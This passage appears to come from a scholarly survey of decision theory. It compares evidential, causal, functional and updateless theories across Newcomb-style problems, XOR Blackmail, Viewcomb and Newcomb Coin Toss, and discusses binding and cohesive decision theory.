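Greene, whose essay appears in the 2018 collection that Ahmed edited, thinks success can still decide the matter if we are clear about what we are testing. He compares decision theorists to pharmacists, who vary the treatment, control for everything else and see who recovers. Decision theorists can do the same in thought experiments, stipulating that the agents' beliefs are accurate.

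Whether one-boxing or two-boxing does better depends on what we vary. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, whether the large box is opaque or transparent. If we instead hold fixed only what is evidentially independent of the act, we get EDT's answer, which is to take one box when the large box is opaque and both when it is transparent. But if we vary the decision theory that people follow, and let the predictor respond to each kind of person, theories that recommend one-boxing do far better in both problems.

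Greene prefers to test theories by how well people do when they follow them. False beliefs or bad luck can stop someone from getting what she wants, but he finds it odd to think that her rationality could too. The test doesn't always favor evidentialist choices. A theory that recommends abstaining in Smoking Lesion fails, because its followers give up some pleasure without protecting themselves from cancer.

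Greene counts only cases where the rewards don't depend on which theory people hold. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar notion of a "fair" problem, which they admit is hard to define. If someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent always loses and other agents may not, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

Schwarz grants that an engineer designing an agent might reasonably ask which theory would earn the most over the agent's lifetime. But an agent who already sees the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether the large one is full or empty. He also doubts that agents who follow FDT would always do best over a lifetime. Suppose a woman knows that having children would make her miserable, and has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she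 would probably not exist, and she would rather exist. FDT therefore recommends that she have children, and she has a much worse life than a causalist would.

Someone who thinks rationality is about choosing the best available act will reject Greene's test. Those who accept the test still don't have to adopt FDT, since updateless EDT also earns $990,010 with transparent boxes.

### XOR Blackmail

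In the transparent-box problem, EDT and CDT agree with each other and disagree with the updateless theories. In XOR Blackmail, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, EDT stands alone. ("XOR" is a logical term for "exactly one of the two".)

A woman has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and also forecasts what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

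- there are no termites, and she will pay
- there are termites, and she will not pay

The letter explains all this. She receives it. Should she pay?

If the predictor never errs and she has received the letter, she will find no termites if she pays, and will lose only $1,000. If she refuses, she will find termites and lose $1,000,000. Under EDT, she therefore pays. She also pays if the predictor is slightly unreliable. For example, if one house in ten has termites and the forecasts are 99% accurate, she should think, after receiving the letter, that there is a 92% chance of termites if she refuses and about a 0.1% chance if she pays.

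But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. Imagine a perfect predictor and 100 women who have heard the rumor, ten of whom have termites.

| | Letters sent | Paid to the predictor | Termite damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them would pay | 90 | $90,000 | $10,000,000 |
| All of them would refuse | 10 | $0 | $10,000,000 |

Under updateless EDT, a woman asks before any letter arrives which policy would be better news. If t is the chance of termites, a policy of paying costs her $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × t. Refusing saves her $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, or $900 when one house in ten has termites, so she refuses even after the letter comes.

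This calculation assumes that, before the letter arrives, her policy is no evidence about whether she has termites. If people with termites were more inclined to refuse, updateless EDT might recommend paying. It would then have the same problem with policies that EDT is supposed to have with acts in Smoking Lesion.

CDT and FDT also imply that she should refuse, but for different reasons. A causalist reasons that paying can't affect whether she has termites, so it would only leave her $1,000 poorer. If she refuses, she believes that she would still have received the letter if she had paid, which implies that the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. A follower of FDT believes that the letter would not have come if she had paid. She thinks her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites.

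The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because the predictor's rule for sending letters connects paying with a sound house, not some hidden cause of the woman's desires. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidentialist pays even if she knows herself perfectly and already expects to pay. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, think cases like this show that EDT is fatally flawed, although they recognize that some readers will be tempted to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the case counts against EDT, but they think their own case of the kidnapped man and the red light is stronger, because it needs no exotic predictor and the man tampers with the warning himself.

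An evidentialist could reply that, of the women who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. They all have the same information, so by Ahmed's way of sorting cases the payers do better. But this comparison leaves out the women who gained from being disposed to refuse. Ninety of the 100 refusers have sound houses, so they never receive a letter and keep their money. Similarly, if we compare only people who see a million in the transparent box, we leave out nearly everyone who would have taken both boxes. When the box is opaque, the comparison leaves nobody out, because everyone chooses with the same information.

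### Updating is a separate question

EDT and updateless EDT recommend different responses to the letter, although both are evidential theories. MacDermott and colleagues explain this by separating two questions that the theories' usual names don't distinguish. They draw each problem as a graph of what influences what, with one variable for the agent's decision rule and another for her act. The predictor's forecast depends on the rule.

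One question is whether the agent should connect her choice to the outcome by evidence, by causal influence, or by the broader kind of influence that FDT gives to her decision procedure. The other question is whether she should evaluate an act in light of what she has observed, or evaluate a rule without taking her observations into account. For an evidentialist, the choice is between two formulas, where E is the expected value and U is how much she values the outcome:

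- EDT: E(U | act, observations)
- updateless EDT: E(U | rule)

Combining the answers gives six theories. MacDermott and colleagues list what each one recommends in both Newcomb problems and in a Prisoners' Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The last column below adds XOR Blackmail.

| | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate | pay |
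| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect | refuse |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect | refuse |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | refuse |

With transparent boxes, the recommendation depends only on whether a theory updates on what the agent sees. FDT recommends taking one box because it is updateless, not because of its broader notion of influence, and even an updateless causalist takes one box. Updating doesn't matter in the dilemma with a copy, since neither player observes anything before choosing.

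An agent who chooses a policy gets the updateless result only if she evaluates the policy as if she hadn't yet seen what is in the boxes. If she instead takes into account that the large box is full, a policy of taking both boxes when it is full is worth $1,001,000, so she would choose that policy and take both.

Updateless choice can also leave an agent worse off, which is clearer with an ordinary blackmailer. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000, but makes the threat only after predicting that she will pay. Once the threat has arrived, both EDT and CDT imply that she should pay. FDT implies that she should refuse, as long as the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than 0.1% of the people who would refuse. If she is targeted by mistake and refuses, she loses $1,000,000 when she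 could have paid $1,000. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, whether the blackmailer wanted $1,000 or only $1, because by then she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and it is easier to apply. An agent can estimate the probabilities it requires by observing how people with various decision rules fare, whereas FDT requires her to know what would be different if her decision procedure gave another output. Nobody can yet say how she could find this out, even in principle. The two theories seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as Smoking Lesion. Wei Dai intended his UDT to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT because it seems to differ from updateless EDT on Smoking Lesion.

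## Paying not to look: choices made in sequence

In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist takes only the opaque box if she can't see inside it, and both boxes if she can. If she knows this about herself, she has a reason not to look. Wells illustrates this in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a game called Viewcomb. The boxes are the same as before, and the predictor has forecast only whether the agent will end up taking one box or two. Before choosing, she may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee not to look.

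Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable. If the evidentialist looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and people who take both can expect $101,000. If she pays the fee, she will face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and expect $900,000 minus the fee. So she should pay up to $799,000 to stay ignorant. A causalist looks for free and takes both boxes, as she would have done without looking.

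I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if it costs almost nothing, since you can ignore what you learn and do what you would have done without it. But the evidentialist can't count on ignoring what she learns, because EDT will require her to act on it.

Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a similar case, Optional Newcomb, where the fee is $1. They find it less troubling for EDT than their own case of the kidnapped man who pays to tamper with a warning light. He has no later choice that the payment could improve, while the agent in Optional Newcomb pays to stop herself from making a later choice that she already expects to regret. She would rather keep the dollar and commit herself to one-boxing, but she doesn't have that option.

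Wells doesn't think Viewcomb refutes EDT either. Evidentialists who pay a small fee still end up much richer than causalists. The only people who do better are those who look and then take one box whatever they see. About one in ten of them sees an empty box and still leaves the $1,000. Wells calls this insane and attributes these people's wealth to the predictor's favoritism. He compares it to a game where an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tended to take one box, one-boxers would be richer, but not because they had chosen well. Evidentialists can accept this, since an agent who knows her own eye color learns nothing about the box from her choice. EDT then recommends taking both boxes.

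### A fair coin and a light

To turn "Why ain'cha rich?" against EDT, Wells needs a case where everyone has the same opportunities. He agrees with Ahmed and Price that Arntzenius's baseball bets don't provide one. Evidentialists lose an average of 70 cents a bet and causalists gain 70 cents, but these averages combine people who were told they would win with people who were told they would lose. Before being told either, an evidentialist would prefer to back the Yankees, as a causalist does.

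Wells adds that a causalist who knows how she makes decisions can't count on the 70 cents. Suppose she hears that she will lose her bet. CDT recommends backing the Yankees only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win. But if she is going to lose, the Yankees will win only if she backs the Red Sox. So CDT recommends the Yankees only if she is less than one-third confident that she will back them, and she can't be if she expects to follow that recommendation. She would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as an evidentialist would.

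Wells's own game, Newcomb Coin Toss, avoids this problem. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying it looks absurd, since she gets the same box either way. But once the coin has settled the contents, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box and sets a light accordingly:

- If the box holds the check and the forecast is that she will take it for free, the light goes on.
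- If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that she will buy it, the light stays off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the light.

She can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. To see what she can learn from the light, suppose that 400 people buy the box and 400 take it for free, and that the predictor is always right.

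| | Buyers who have the check | Free takers who have the check |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| Light off | 100 of 300 | 0 of 100 |
| Everyone | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |

Half of each group has the check, but among people who see the same light, buyers have an extra one-third chance of having it. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Having the check instead of the invoice is worth $10,000, so the extra chance is worth $3,333, which is more than the price of the box. If the light is on, buying is worth $3,000 under EDT and taking the box for free is worth $2,667. If it is off, the values are −$3,667 and −$4,000. The evidentialist therefore buys in both cases, and she would also do so if the predictor were 99% reliable.

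Before she looks, though, she doesn't want to buy, because her choice is then no evidence about the check. Buying the box is worth −$2,000 on average, and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She foresees that she will buy the box if she sees the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box for free. She loses an average of $1,000. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free because buying it can't change what is inside, and gains an average of $1,000.

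The game does not favor causalists, because a coin toss determines what is in the box before the predictor does anything. Wells concludes that evidentialists are poorer because EDT recommends bad choices, and he suggests that causalists now ask "when it's fair, why ya poor?" in reply to the old taunt.

### Whether the two agents face the same problem

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem where evidentialists do worse than causalists with the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example could be any of four different problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers a case where causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer.

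Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the complaint behind this reply. When the two agents decide whether to pay the fee, the evidentialist expects to follow EDT later and the causalist expects to follow CDT. The comparison is unfair because they have different evidence about what will happen. A causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before seeing the light would also pay the $2,000.

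Weatherson doesn't think evidentialists can consistently make this complaint. In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist expects the opaque box to be full and a causalist expects it to be empty. If such differences in expectation make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't appeal to their wealth either. An evidentialist could reply that someone in front of Newcomb's boxes is still making the choice that her expectations depend on, whereas someone deciding whether to pay the fee must take her later choice as given. The difference is real, but it supports Ahmed only if we already think opportunities depend on what an agent can expect from her present choice.

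Weatherson also offers a game designed to avoid the complaint. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed, and wants to guess correctly. The demon has already predicted the player's strategy, meaning what she would do on heads and on tails. If the demon can learn nothing about the coin from her choice, or is surprised by it, the demon guesses at random. The player's payoffs are as follows:

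| Coin | Player's choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone chooses Up. On tails, an evidentialist expects the demon to have predicted whatever she does. If she chooses Up, the demon learns nothing from her choice and guesses at random, so she expects 34. If she chooses Down, the demon correctly guesses tails, and she gets 44. She therefore chooses Down. Her choice then always reveals how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

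Causalists disagree about what to do on tails. Up is better by 12 if the demon predicted Up, and Down is better by 4 if the demon predicted Down. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT favors the option with the larger possible advantage, so the player always chooses Up. The demon then has to guess at random, and the player's average payoff is 127. Other causal theories give the same answer as EDT here, allow either choice, or make the answer depend on what the player initially expects to do. Weatherson's game therefore shows only that EDT does worse than some causal theories.

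He argues that Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply, because everyone would choose Up on heads and everyone knows this. A player who sees tails therefore has the same beliefs about what would have happened on heads, whichever theory she follows. But an evidentialist can still answer, as she did in the transparent-box problem, that Down is foreseeably better once she has seen tails, because the prize of 400 was available only on heads and she can no longer win it.

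Weatherson wants evidentialists to stop using "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments, though he isn't trying to refute EDT. A change to the game shows the problem with these arguments. If the prize of 400 were less than 60, evidentialists would do better on average than followers of Gallow's theory. Yet that prize doesn't affect what either theory recommends on tails, the only case where their recommendations differ. It does affect what updateless EDT recommends, because the best policy is always to choose Up if the prize is 400, but to choose Up on heads and Down on tails if it is below 60.

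### Letting her bind herself

Evidentialists can also blame their losses on being unable to bind themselves to a later choice. Wells imagines an agent who writes her choices on a card, gives it to a proxy and watches from a soundproof glass cell as the proxy carries them out. In Newcomb Coin Toss, an evidentialist would write that she will pay no fee and take the box for free, and so would do exactly as well as a causalist.

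Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended this kind of excuse in 2004 with a case that affects both EDT and CDT. Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half the size of the one before. She will be expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Taking one more slice never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so under either theory she accepts every slice and is expelled. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number. They conclude that her expulsion shows how useful binding can be and doesn't show that either theory is wrong.

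Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that this excuse would help evidentialists more than causalists. An evidentialist who could bind herself before seeing the transparent boxes would commit to leaving the thousand, and she would also commit to backing the Yankees. But if Newcomb's predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, a causalist would see no point in binding herself to one-boxing, because it would be too late to affect the contents. If we excused every loss that binding would prevent, evidentialists could keep their argument from riches and causalists would lose their best replies to it.

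Meacham nevertheless rejects the excuse. Someone who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. Giving her good advice doesn't make up for giving bad advice to someone who can't bind herself. Omniscience would help too, but we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

Wells agrees, and adds that being unable to bind oneself doesn't explain the difference in wealth, because causalists in Newcomb Coin Toss can't bind themselves either and still make money. He and Meacham accept a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This principle doesn't help EDT, because CDT avoids the loss without binding.

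The case also shows that EDT can recommend following a different theory. Before an evidentialist sees the light, EDT would recommend that she make sure she follows CDT afterwards, if she could. This is surprising because she expects to remain rational and to keep her memories and values. Meacham finds a similar problem for CDT in the case of the apple.

### Acting as if she had bound herself

If binding would help, perhaps an agent who can't bind herself should just do what she would have bound herself to do. Meacham proposes a rule of this kind, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It closely resembles Wei Dai's UDT of the year before. In its evidential version, the agent ranks each strategy S by

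CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w | S) · iu(w)

Here w runs over the ways the world might be, ic is her initial confidence in each, and iu is how much she initially values each. A strategy specifies an act for every decision problem she might face. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it specifies for her present situation.

In Newcomb Coin Toss, she would therefore pay no fee and take the box, whatever the light showed. She needs neither unusual willpower nor a plan made beforehand. She still takes account of what she learns, since a strategy can specify different acts for different evidence, but she uses her initial beliefs to decide how to respond to the evidence.

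The obvious objection is that she should do what seems reasonable given what she believes now. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means having the highest expected value by her current beliefs, because that is the rule he is questioning. He thinks we should judge a decision theory by whether its recommendations are intuitively right.

By that standard, cohesive decision theory has problems too. Its evidential version recommends leaving the thousand in the transparent-box problem, which Meacham admits is counterintuitive. The theory also gives bad advice to an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she doesn't expect to stay sober. This seems a more serious problem than the transparent boxes, because she would be relying on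 a later choice that she doesn't expect to make. An evidentialist who pays to avoid seeing the light at least takes her own future behavior into account.

It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. Using the first beliefs a person had seems arbitrary. Meacham prefers the set of beliefs a person should have with no evidence at all, though philosophers disagree about whether only one such set is rational. EDT avoids this question because it uses the agent's current beliefs.

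### Whether EDT and UDT really disagree

Some people sympathetic to both theories think they don't conflict, because EDT evaluates acts and UDT evaluates policies. Buying the box can be the best act once she sees the light, even if not buying it is the best policy. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, study a framework that allows both kinds of evaluation. It extends Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory so that an agent can value conditionals as well as acts. A plan is then a conditional, such as "if the light is on, take the box for free", and dynamic consistency restricts how her valuation of it may change over time.

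But an agent who sees the light must either buy the box or not, and the right choice is different under each theory. Someone who thinks the theories are compatible must still say which one she should follow.

Some defenders of updateless choice argue that she should follow the policy. They think a decision problem should include how the agent came to be in her situation, as well as her beliefs and options at that moment, so that we can compare how different decision rules fare in it. By this test, a rule that makes its followers pay to avoid seeing a light does badly. They also argue that a single agent's choices should serve a common purpose. The evidentialist in Newcomb Coin Toss spends $2,000 to stop her later self from doing what that self will think is best, even though both want the same money.

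An evidentialist can reply that her earlier and later selves disagree because the later one knows more. We don't usually think someone has a reason to carry out an old plan when her new evidence favors another act. The reply is weaker here than usual, because she knew in advance that she would want to buy the box whatever the light showed. In the transparent-box problem, the evidence is more informative, since she sees that the million is there.

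Another argument is that evidentialists shouldn't update at all, because updating can make them count the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman is 50% confident in a mathematical claim, and a calculator with a 1% error rate tells her that it is true. She can take a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The calculator's answer makes her 99% confident, so she should expect to lose about $9 on the bet and refuse it.

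Now suppose that the universe is so large that it contains many copies of her, each with her own calculator. She cares about their total winnings, and everyone who gets the same answer will make the same choice. If the claim is true, 99% of the copies are told so and win the bet. If it is false, only 1% are told that it is true and lose. Using her updated confidence, she calculates the average winnings per copy as

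0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $0.88

and takes the bet. She has used the calculator's answer once to become more confident in the claim, and again to work out how many copies would be betting. If she instead uses her original 50% confidence, she expects an average loss of about $4.50 per copy and refuses.

This doesn't show that every evidentialist should stop updating, because an evidentialist could rule out only the possibilities in which nobody sees what she sees. In a large enough universe, some copy of her gets each answer whether or not the claim is true, so she would rule out nothing and refuse the bet. In a small world with transparent boxes, she could still rule out that the large box is empty, and take both boxes. Critics answer that if evidentialists can choose well without updating, they have no reason to update even in this limited way.

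The argument also assumes that she cares about her copies. Suppose there are just two, A and B, and neither knows which she is. Each has a button. If A presses hers, A loses $1 and B gains $2, while B's button does nothing. Under EDT, with or without updating, both press. But if A first learns that she is A, an evidentialist who cares about both copies will still press, while a selfish one will keep her dollar, although before learning which copy she was, she would have wanted A to press.
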